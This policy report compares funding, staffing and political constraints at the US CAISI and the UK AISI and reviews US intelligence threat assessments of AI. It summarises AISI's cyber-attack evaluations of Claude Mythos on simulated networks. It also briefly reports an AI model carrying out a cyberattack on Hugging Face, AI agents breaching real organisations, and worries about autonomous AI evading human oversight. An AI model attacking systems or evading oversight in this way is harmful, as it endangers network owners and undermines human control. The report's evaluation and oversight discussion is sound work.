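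*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 article in Transformer, reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which is the best public indication of CAISI's size. Transformer is a news site whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety work. CAISI's 2026 budget of $15 million would pay for about 43 technical employees, with nothing left for computing, if each costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, as the Institute for Progress estimates. Staff on loan from other agencies could raise the total.

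### Three years at $10 million

Besides its appropriation, CAISI has received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the federal government. The fund approved the loan before the centre was renamed in 2025, to pay for tools that test AI models and help agencies adopt them safely. CAISI has spread the money over two years.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Share of the loan | Total |
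|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | None | $10 million |
| 2025 | $10 million | About $5 million | About $15 million |
| 2026 | $10 million | About $5 million | About $15 million |
| 2027 | Undecided in mid-November 2026 (White House request: $27 million) | None planned | Undecided |

If Congress appropriates $10 million again for 2027, CAISI's budget will still fall by a third once the loan runs out.

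The $10 million for 2026 is also a maximum. Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending, quotes the appropriation's explanatory statement as giving NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, but CAISI only "up to" $10 million. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than 20 other organisations, including the Institute for Progress, asked House appropriators for more in 2027.

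The White House had already asked for a larger CAISI budget. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a July hearing, describes the request. It would add about $16 million, bringing the budget to $27 million, and pay for 34 new AI posts. If the estimate of 43 people is roughly right, those posts would nearly double the staff. About $11 million of the increase would go on testing American and foreign systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats. The other $5 million would pay for research on frontier models and for publishing evaluations of them.

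The same request would cut NIST's total budget by 53.8%, to $853.9 million. About two-thirds of that cut comes from one-off projects that Congress added in 2026, so the total exaggerates the change in NIST's normal work. But the White House also proposed cutting quantum research by $28 million and biotechnology by $19 million. It was willing to expand CAISI while cutting other science, which is evidence against the idea that the president's budget officials wanted CAISI to decline.

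Congress has moved more slowly. AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026) reports that the House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 bill for Commerce, Justice and science agencies by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May. A summary by the committee's Democrats shows that the bill cuts NIST's research funding, excluding community projects, by $119 million. The bill keeps $175 million for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which advises small manufacturers and which the White House wanted to close. That is more than 17 times CAISI's appropriation. The difference may be partly because members of Congress can visit and name the firms the partnership helps, while few voters will ever see CAISI's test results.

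The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its 2027 bills only on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes a balance between law enforcement, national security, economic development, scientific research and space exploration. It also promises substantial extra money for the 2030 census, which the Constitution requires. These priorities do compete with CAISI for money, but CAISI's $10 million is about one eight-thousandth of the bill's $81 billion total. Even a tenfold increase would hardly affect the other programmes. CAISI's budget is more likely to have stayed flat because few appropriators fought for it than because they could not afford more, although supporters of any small programme could make the same argument.

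### The $100 million amendment

In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI into law and provide $20 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, told the July hearing that CAISI needed "closer to $100 million a year". The witness, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that CAISI could use more resources.

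Accounts differ on why the bill stayed at $20 million. FedScoop reports that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million while the committee was revising the bill, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the discussions, reports that a procedural rule stopped amendments before anyone formally introduced them. The rule bars bills from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and CAISI's ceiling was $20 million.

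Both accounts can be mostly right. Members of Congress sometimes offer an amendment to make a point and withdraw it before a vote, so Obernolte may have argued for $100 million in public while knowing that the rule would block it. Transformer's sources may have been describing earlier negotiations or amendments by other members. Either way, the committee never voted on the larger sum. The difference matters for explaining low investment because the ceiling is a procedural obstacle, whereas Obernolte's stated reason was missing information about CAISI's needs. He was confident enough about those needs to repeat the $100 million figure a few weeks later, which makes the ceiling look like the more important obstacle.

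H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million for CAISI, $7 million less than the White House requested, and appropriators could still provide less. The bill's main benefit may be stability, since a future administration could not easily abolish a centre established by law, and engineers might be more willing to join it. The bill would also require a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more money and powers.

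### What the full job would cost

The Institute for Progress has published the most detailed public estimate of CAISI's costs, covering two versions of the centre. A limited version, at $26 million a year, would run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write baseline standards, but skip many secondary duties. An "equipped" version, at $84 million, would carry out everything in the Action Plan that concerns readiness for advanced AI. The White House's request for $27 million is close to the cost of the limited version. But officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which have much stronger hacking abilities than earlier models.

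The larger estimate starts from the staff that each duty would need.

| Part of the equipped version | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Leadership, support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | About $32 million |

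To estimate staff numbers, the institute's researchers spoke to members of leading evaluation organisations and looked at bodies such as AISI. They assumed a salary of $195,200 for everyone and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs. They then added 10% for further overheads, and set contracts at 10% and computing at 8% of the resulting sum. In these proportions, the whole $84 million would pay for roughly 185 people and less than $6 million of computing.

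The computing figure may be too low, because testers often have to run an AI agent through a long task many times, with different tools and instructions, to find out the most it can do. The single salary figure overstates the cost of administrators, as the institute acknowledges, but understates the cost of senior researchers. A larger uncertainty is whether every duty is worth its cost. The estimate shows what the Action Plan would cost if CAISI carried it out properly, but not whether the last $10 million would do more good at CAISI than at another agency.

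The institute also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of its budget that Britain spends on AISI. This figure is a poor guide to need, because testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. The institute's own estimate is $84 million, about a tenth as much. Obernolte's figure is close to that, but he may have been relying on similar advice.

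### Recruiting testers

CAISI would probably struggle to hire so many people quickly even if Congress provided the money. Ordinary federal salaries stop at $195,200, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earns more than $500,000, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. Even with bonuses, a federal employee's total pay usually cannot exceed $250,600. Recruits may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, which could cost an early employee of an AI company more than the pay cut.

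Officials have some ways round these limits. The federal personnel office has allowed agencies to skip many usual hiring steps for technical AI jobs until 2028, and it can approve higher pay for critical posts. The Institute for Progress adds that NIST can use special pay scales for senior scientists. Mahmood points out that faster hiring helps agencies select a candidate but does not make the job more attractive.

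Kratsios told the July hearing that CAISI should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", limited periods in government. An engineer may accept lower pay for a year or two but not for a career. However, a small team then keeps losing people who have just learned how its tests work, and some of them will return to the companies whose models they tested.

Low pay has not kept every expert away. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. But the Associated Press reports in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* that staff have also left, though it does not say how many or why. So it is hard to tell whether CAISI has too little money to hire the people who want to join,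 or too few applicants to use the money it has.

### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns was a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic.

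The removal may have made recruitment harder. Most people who have built frontier models have worked at one of a few companies, and an engineer at one of them now has to consider whether a political quarrel involving that company could end a government job within a week. There is no public evidence of a general ban on people from AI companies, and Christiano was still at CAISI when Transformer described the centre in the summer.

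Burns's successor was Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, after about three months in the job. The next day OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A department official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). If so, his departure is little evidence of a policy dispute, but it does show that the department had not found a permanent director by then. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and was already considering candidates. In November CAISI still had no permanent leader.

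CAISI also had little influence on the government's most important AI decisions. In June the administration blocked access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested one of them a few days earlier, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. But presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the decision, and the tests apparently made little difference.

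In July the White House left CAISI off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of security flaws across government. This omission is weaker evidence of exclusion, because the list included the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of.

### The halt to published assessments

The White House also restricted what CAISI could publish. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre as national security concerns grew. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director (Budd, 2026). He cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing findings from its tests of frontier models, and asked the administration to let the centre continue its work and publish "to the extent possible".

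The halt did not cover everything, at least at first. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. CAISI then tested the model and published an assessment, which NDTV mentioned on 21 July. The administration has not published the terms of the halt. The White House may have exempted Chinese models, or perhaps models that anyone can download, such as GLM-5.2, or it may have approved this assessment separately. By 8 November the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, so the restriction may have widened over the summer.

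There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help criminals before the model's developer can fix the problem. Secrecy can also make companies more willing to hand over unreleased models. Budd accepted that the government had security interests but argued that published findings help outside researchers and companies. He mentioned CAISI's work on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which revealed serious security weaknesses and gave businesses a reason to avoid the models.

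The halt also conflicted with the administration's budget request. In April officials asked for $5 million for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models, but by June they had reportedly stopped publishing them. Mythos may have changed their minds, or budget officials and security advisers may have wanted different things from CAISI. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that testing continued.

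### Reporting to the White House

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It is unclear whether the office can give the staff orders, change their findings or decide which models they test.

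Supporters of a closer relationship argue that it could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The dispute over Anthropic's models makes this plausible, because people close to the president settled it while CAISI sat several levels down in a department with many other responsibilities. If CAISI's staff could brief presidential advisers directly, the centre's tests might affect the next decision. Advisers who found those briefings useful would have a reason to defend CAISI's budget.

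Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that the White House could change or suppress findings inconvenient for the AI industry. This risk is greater when CAISI does not publish its results, because outsiders cannot compare them with what officials say in public. Direct access could also take CAISI's few dozen staff away from developing new tests if they had to write urgent briefings. Whether the influence is worth the lost work on tests depends on how many requests the office makes, which nobody outside government knows.

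### Which explanation fits the evidence

CAISI's flat budget fits the bureaucratic explanation fairly well. By July 2026 Obernolte and Lofgren, leading members of their House committee, and Kratsios, the president's science adviser, all supported more money, but a House rule kept the bill at $20 million and the appropriation stayed at $10 million. The long budget cycle partly explains why their support did not produce money within a few months, since most of the 2026 money was committed before Mythos appeared.

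But procedure does not fully explain CAISI's small budget, because the administration had other ways to find money. The Institute for Progress says that roughly 70% of NIST's main research account, worth about $1.1 billion, is flexible. Commerce also has a fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. The "up to" in Congress's instructions may have discouraged NIST from giving CAISI more than $10 million from its research account, but it is a weaker reason for not using Commerce's fund. If officials considered using that fund and decided against it, CAISI's small budget is partly deliberate.

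The removal of Burns and the publication halt were deliberate, so they are stronger evidence of a considered choice than the flat budget is. But they do not show that leaders thought AI risk unimportant. Burns lost his job over his connection with Anthropic, and the reported reason for the halt was national security. An executive order in June also directed the National Security Agency and other bodies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Some government testing may therefore have moved into secret budgets, and if so, CAISI's $10 million understates what the United States spends. Without records of how leaders weighed the options, it is unclear whether they knowingly accepted less risk assessment.

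CAISI's work suggests that officials did not simply lack information. By May 2026 its staff had completed more than 40 evaluations, published findings of security weaknesses in Chinese models, and apparently tested one of the Anthropic models before the government blocked it. Senior officials could have learned from the staff that frontier models posed security risks. Kratsios and Obernolte already accepted that the centre was short of money.

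Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight, for example, will miss a serious mistake made along the way. The Institute for Progress adds that questions about flaws in AI systems already running on sensitive government networks go unanswered because nobody has the resources to investigate. Low investment is therefore at least partly responsible for that lack of knowledge. The halt in publishing reports may also have left Congress less informed. Congress decides CAISI's budget, and by August it was asking why the reports had stopped.

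## The British AI Security Institute

Britain and the United States founded their AI testing bodies in the same year, and both test models from many of the same companies, but Britain's AISI has several times as much money as the American CAISI. The two governments had similar information and made different decisions, so comparing them helps test the explanations for low investment.

### From taskforce to institute

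In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce. Ministers wanted it to help Britain build and use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, as well as make them safe, so the funding was partly industrial policy. In June Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth as chairman, a technology investor who had warned in the Financial Times about a race to build "God-like AI". Hogarth reported directly to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. He later wrote that the department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived.

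In November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent institute. His government promised to fund it at the 2024/25 level every year until the end of the decade, if it could show that it still needed the money. The institute survived a change of government. In February 2025 Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it and directed it towards national security risks and crime prevention, as ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) describes. He also said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

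The institute pays its engineers more than ordinary civil servants by adding a technical allowance to their salaries. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, with the allowance making up more than half of the total at the top of the range. The top figure is about $195,000, almost exactly the cap on ordinary American federal salaries, so even with this exception to British pay rules, the institute does not pay more than CAISI can.

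AISI says it had more than 100 technical staff by June 2026, not counting its policy, operations and strategy teams. Its senior scientists had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Transformer estimates that AISI has over three times as many staff as CAISI. CAISI's budget could pay for about 43 people, and if it employs that many, Transformer's estimate would put AISI's staff at 130 or more.

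AISI also has unusually close links to the intelligence agencies and the prime minister's office. The director of GCHQ joined the taskforce's advisory board in 2023. Transformer reported that Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, became AISI's interim director in September 2025. Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so she could brief him directly on test results.

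That route depended on one person, Jade Leung. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, had not yet named a new adviser.

### A flat budget and then an increase

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its money comes from the 2025 spending review, which gave it £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October 2025, DSIT (2025) published yearly figures of £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The £240 million is the total for those last four years, though newspapers sometimes quote it beside the annual budget as if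 it were an extra grant.

The budget falls by 9% in cash terms in the first year of the plan, and inflation then reduces its value. The table is based on the assumption that prices rise by 2% a year, the Bank of England's target.

| Financial year | Planned budget | Value in 2025/26 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66 million | £66.0 million |
| 2026/27 | £60 million | £58.8 million |
| 2027/28 | £60 million | £57.7 million |
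| 2028/29 | £60 million | £56.5 million |
| 2029/30 | £60 million | £55.4 million |

Inflation reduces the real value of the £240 million by about £11.5 million over the four years. By 2029/30 AISI would be able to buy 16% less than in 2025/26, or 19% less if prices rose by 3% a year. The loss could be larger, because AISI's main cost is probably skilled staff, whose pay in the private sector has risen quickly.

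DSIT said in a footnote that the money was for "planned activity to maintain current operations". But it planned to more than double the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative science, to £400 million, and said it would look for chances to add more. In the 2025 spending review, the government also raised the intelligence agencies' budget by £600 million in real terms. Ministers who praised AISI as world-leading had therefore decided to keep it at about its existing size while other priorities grew. The drop from £66 million might partly reflect one-off costs in 2025/26, and DSIT warned that all the figures were only a guide because it might move money between programmes.

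A year into the plan, on 24 October 2026, the Treasury announced another £120 million for AISI's testing, research and technical standards, equal to half the original four-year total. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the years in which AISI will receive the money. If the Treasury spreads it evenly over the last three years of the plan, AISI will have £100 million a year, about what the taskforce received at the start.

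### How much more Britain spends

Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while another common comparison puts it at about eight times. Both can be right, because the ratio depends on which year's British figure the writer uses and whether the American figure includes CAISI's share of a temporary loan.

*UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News, late October 2026) converts £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. The sums below use that rate.

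| AISI budget | In dollars | Compared with $15 million (CAISI with the loan) | Compared with $10 million (CAISI without it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £66 million (2025/26) | $88.6 million | 5.9 times | 8.9 times |
| £60 million (2026/27) | $80.5 million | 5.4 times | 8.1 times |

Transformer's figure matches the first row with the loan included, and the one-eighth figure matches the second row without it. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, compares £66 million with $10 million, which makes AISI's budget look nearly nine times as large as CAISI's. The ratio of 5.4 is probably the fairest comparison of what the two bodies could spend in 2026, since CAISI could use the loan and DSIT had planned £60 million for AISI. However, AISI was still advertising funding of £66 million a year in June 2026, two months after the lower figure was due to take effect.

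These ratios exclude computing that the bodies do not pay for themselves. AISI has priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers. It also spends some of its money on grants to outside scientists rather than on its own testing. The comparison leaves out any classified testing by the US National Security Agency.

The funding gap between AISI and CAISI could soon widen. A budget of £100 million ($134 million) a year would give AISI five times the $27 million that the White House requested for CAISI in 2027 and more than 13 times the $10 million that Congress has provided in the past.

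### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's best-known work is its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The testers gave the model access to simulated networks and told it to attack them, to measure what it could do under direction, not whether it would attack anyone on its own initiative.

AISI began with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each exercise tests a single skill, and a real attacker has to combine many over hours or weeks.

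For this reason the institute had built a longer exercise, "The Last Ones", that imitates an attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the testers estimate a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the exercise, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos was still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker with more money might do better.

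Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. By a standard statistical calculation, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. This uncertainty matters less because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success.

Repeated attacks would be harder on a defended network. The simulation had no security staff trying to stop the model, and Mythos was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. Mythos also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. Mythos failed a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which involves the computers that control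 industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is little evidence of whether it could attack the equipment.

These results went out of date quickly. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. A government that had tested Mythos only once would have underestimated it, which is an argument for a permanent staff of testers instead of occasional studies.

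The clearest government user of this work is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps organisations defend their networks. It published advice with AISI on how defenders can prepare for frontier AI and use it themselves, and AISI directed readers of the evaluation to the centre's basic security scheme. There is weaker evidence that ministers used the work. In a speech responding to Mythos that April, Dan Jarvis, the security minister, called for a "national cyber shield" that would repair software flaws automatically. But Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* reports that he cited the flaws Mythos had found in widely used software, not its performance in the British simulation. Anthropic's own announcement might have been enough to prompt the speech.

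AI companies use AISI's findings too. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety documents for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for Mythos and a related model, list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that Britain's extra funding produces useful results, although CAISI may have given the companies findings that they did not publish.

### AI in the rest of the British government

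The methods that the rest of government uses to rank threats do not suit frontier AI well. The National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, covers emergencies such as floods, terrorist attacks and power cuts. Officials describe a reasonable worst case for each and estimate how likely it is, within two years for deliberate attacks and five years for accidents and natural hazards. Planners can then work out what staff and equipment they would need.

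The 2023 register treated AI mainly as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-running problem that gradually makes other dangers worse. In July 2025 the government moved such risks, including AI, into a separate document, the Chronic Risks Analysis. This lets officials consider slow changes that a two-year forecast would miss. But a chronic risk has no single worst case from which a planner could calculate that the country needs, say, 50 more testers. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, the emergency would fall under cyberattacks in the main register, and the people preparing for it might never have to consider how capable the next model will be.

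In his annual speech on 16 October 2025, MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said that the service had to think about future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight and control. He said he was not predicting a Hollywood film and was generally optimistic about technology, but that "it would be reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm." He said that GCHQ and AISI should also be thinking about these risks.

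In the same speech, McCallum said the number of people MI5 was investigating over threats from foreign states had risen 35% in a year. He did not say how many staff worked on autonomous AI. The speech is good evidence against an information gap at the top of MI5, but it does not show whether work on AI took staff time away from terrorism or state threats.

Before the taskforce existed, parliamentary committees had criticised how little attention the centre of government gave to long-term threats. In 2021 the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy found that new arrangements under Boris Johnson would cut the prime minister's time in National Security Council meetings by roughly 65%. The same year, a House of Lords committee on risk planning complained that the government spent too much time reacting to crises, and it wanted officials to look more than two years ahead. Neither report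 was about AI, but they help explain why direct access to Sunak was valuable to Hogarth, who did not have to wait for his subject to reach the Council's agenda.

AISI's position in a science department may also protect its staff from being moved to urgent work. The NCSC handled more than 200 nationally significant cyber incidents in a year, twice as many as the year before, Computer Weekly reports. If AISI's testers worked there, managers would have good reasons to borrow them. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that AISI will help develop ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. In an emergency, that work could take its researchers away from longer studies.

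### Why Britain spent more

A gap in information alone cannot explain why Britain and the United States invested so differently for their size. The two are easiest to compare in spring 2023, before either had a testing body. That May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic met Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House and Sunak in Downing Street within three weeks of each other. Neither government had a clear advantage in knowledge, yet Britain committed £100 million, while CAISI's first annual appropriation was $10 million.

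Later years are a poorer test because the early investment gave British ministers their own information. AISI could show them how Mythos behaved on a network that AISI had designed. Alarming results may then have helped AISI get more money, as the information explanation predicts. The October 2026 funding increase fits this pattern, but it also followed a summer in which AI agents broke into real organisations, so it is unclear how much AISI's results contributed.

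The two countries' budget processes explain some of the gap. A British prime minister with a Commons majority can usually pass a budget, whereas an American president needs Congress to appropriate the money. But even granting the White House's $27 million request in full would close only about a quarter of the gap between CAISI's appropriation and AISI's £60 million. Congress may have a larger effect than this suggests, because officials tend not to request sums they expect it to refuse.

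Sunak's personal support is a good explanation for the taskforce's speed, its unusual chairman and its exemption from normal pay rules, but it does not explain why Labour kept the institute after he lost office in 2024. By then AISI had staff, agreements with companies and a place in DSIT's budget, and closing it would have required a deliberate decision. CAISI's original $10 million has similarly lasted for years. Both governments may have renewed most of what they began with, in which case a few decisions in 2023 explain much of the difference between the two institutes in 2026.

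The Bletchley summit is a weaker explanation for the initial £100 million, because Sunak's government announced that money before it announced the summit. Harris also announced the American institute in London that same week, so both countries created institutes around the time of the summit but funded them very differently. Hosting the summit may still have given Sunak a deadline for turning a temporary taskforce into something permanent.

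Britain also had a reason to invest that the United States lacked. American companies build most of the leading models, and even Google DeepMind, based in London, belongs to an American company. A British government that wants a say in how these companies behave can offer them expert testing. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, complained in October 2026 that much of the technology on which national security would depend "is being developed outside this country". techUK, which represents technology companies and had lobbied for the extra £120 million, welcomed it in *Budget Bytes* partly because AISI is a source of British influence. Both statements came three years after the taskforce began, so they are better evidence of why Britain kept investing than of why it started.

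That influence proved fragile in September 2026. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give British testers their latest models until Americans had tested them. Infosecurity Magazine describes a broader block on testing bodies outside the United States. By 12 October the British government had negotiated with the White House and AISI was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Treasury announced the extra £120 million on 24 October. More money can make AISI's work more useful to the companies and the US government, but it cannot guarantee access to models if an American president wants to withhold them.

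## American intelligence agencies and AI risk

CAISI and AISI have public budgets, but American intelligence agencies do not publish what they spend on frontier AI risk assessment or how many people they assign to it. Outsiders have to work from the agencies' annual public threat report, the known duties of a few offices, and an episode in early 2025 when a Chinese AI company surprised senior officials.

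### AI in the annual threat assessments

Congress requires the intelligence agencies to report each year on worldwide threats. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), prepares the report with the other agencies.

In February 2024 the U.S. Intelligence Community (2024) discussed AI in a roughly one-page section called "Disruptive Technology", which also covered biotechnology and stealth materials. Only about 200 words were on AI. The analysts worried mostly about misuse, including deepfakes, misinformation, AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons. They also expected governments to use AI to harass their critics abroad.

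Unlike the previous year's edition, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) has no technology chapter. It sorts threats by perpetrator, first drug traffickers and terrorists, then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It treats AI as something foreign governments develop and use. It reports that China wanted to overtake the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, and that its armed forces probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate people. It also reports that Russia was making deepfakes and using AI against drones. Sorting threats by perpetrator leaves no obvious place for an accident, or for an American model that does harm without a foreign government behind it.

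The technology chapter returned in March 2026, ahead of the material on military, cyber and nuclear threats. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gave AI about 400 words in 34 pages, and quantum computing about 250. Most of the AI passage concerns competition with China, advanced chips and the use of AI in war. But the analysts wrote that humans must "maintain control of the machines", and that military and intelligence uses of AI need careful engineering to reduce the risk of AI autonomy before wide deployment. They did not estimate how likely a loss of control was or describe what it might look like.

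| Assessment | Where AI appears | Foreign rival | Misuse | System acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Technology section and China chapter | China's investment and military research | Deepfakes, viruses, chemical weapons, repression | Not in the technology section |
| 2025 | China and Russia chapters | China's plan to lead by 2030 | Fake news, false personas, deepfakes | Not in either country's technology section |
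| 2026 | Technology chapter | China as "the most capable competitor" | Offensive cyber operations, briefly | Two sentences on human control and autonomy |

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI as far more prominent in the 2026 assessment than in those of 2024 and 2025. The contrast with 2025 is clear, but compared with 2024, the new assessment only places AI more prominently and gives it about 200 more words. The agencies finished the 2026 assessment in mid-March, about three weeks before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so it cannot show how they reacted to that model or to the incidents of the summer.

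Intelligence leaders discussed AI-generated disinformation at length in 2024 but barely mentioned it by 2026. Defense One links this change to the Trump administration's wider campaign against government work on misinformation. European officials were still warning about the problem at the time, so the change probably reflects American policy more than a reduced danger.

### Why page counts are a poor guide to staffing

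The space a subject gets in a public report has little to do with the work behind it. AI takes up 400 words of the 34-page 2026 assessment, or about 3%, but its share of the agencies' effort could be much larger or much smaller. The assessment projects in one sentence that the number of missiles able to reach the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. That projection probably rests on years of work with satellites, radar and secret sources, whereas one well-read analyst could have written most of the AI passage from newspapers.

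Subjects can also disappear from the public report while remaining important. In 2025 ODNI named two Chinese hacking campaigns: Volt Typhoon, which prepared for attacks on American infrastructure, and Salt Typhoon, which broke into telephone companies. The 2026 assessment names neither, although it still calls China the most active cyber threat to American networks. The National Interest (2026) criticised the agencies for hedging on specific, ongoing cyber operations. The missing names are not evidence that the analysts who followed these hackers had moved to other work.

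The report's structure also follows political priorities. Tulsi Gabbard (2026), then Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that the assessment followed a "structure of priorities". She apparently meant the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy, which she had just cited. The 2024 assessment came with a warning that the order of topics did not necessarily reflect their importance.

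All three reports also focus mainly on the next year, so an analyst who believed that AI systems would become very dangerous in 2030 might have little to contribute, even if many colleagues agreed. All three introductions leave some room for long-range threats by including cases where acting soon could prevent a greater danger.

### Using AI and studying its dangers

Much of what the agencies spend on AI pays for tools, and a budget could list people with very different jobs as AI staff. An analyst might use a language model to summarise intercepted messages. An engineer might check whether an enemy could hide instructions in those messages that would make the model leak secrets, which mainly protects the agency's own systems. A third person might do frontier AI risk assessment, such as investigating whether a terrorist group could use the same model to design a pathogen.

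Published writing on AI and intelligence also often concerns tools. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026), for example, discusses how armed forces can gain an advantage by analysing information better. Goldman is a cyber strategist at the National Security Agency (NSA), but the article is not evidence that the NSA has more people studying what AI might do to the United States.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their purpose was to develop AI for military and administrative work rather than to assess whether the companies' models were dangerous. The maximum value of each contract was 20 times CAISI's annual appropriation, though the Pentagon did not have to spend the full amount.

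Using AI can still help an agency understand the technology's risks. Analysts who work with a model every day learn where it makes things up and how easily users can bypass its safeguards. But they learn only about the tasks they do, and few will spend a week testing whether the model can hack into a power station.

### Who studies the dangers

Several bodies have duties that include some part of frontier AI risk assessment. The table lists the main ones outside CAISI.

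| Body | Founded | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council | 1979 | Assessments that combine the views of all the agencies |
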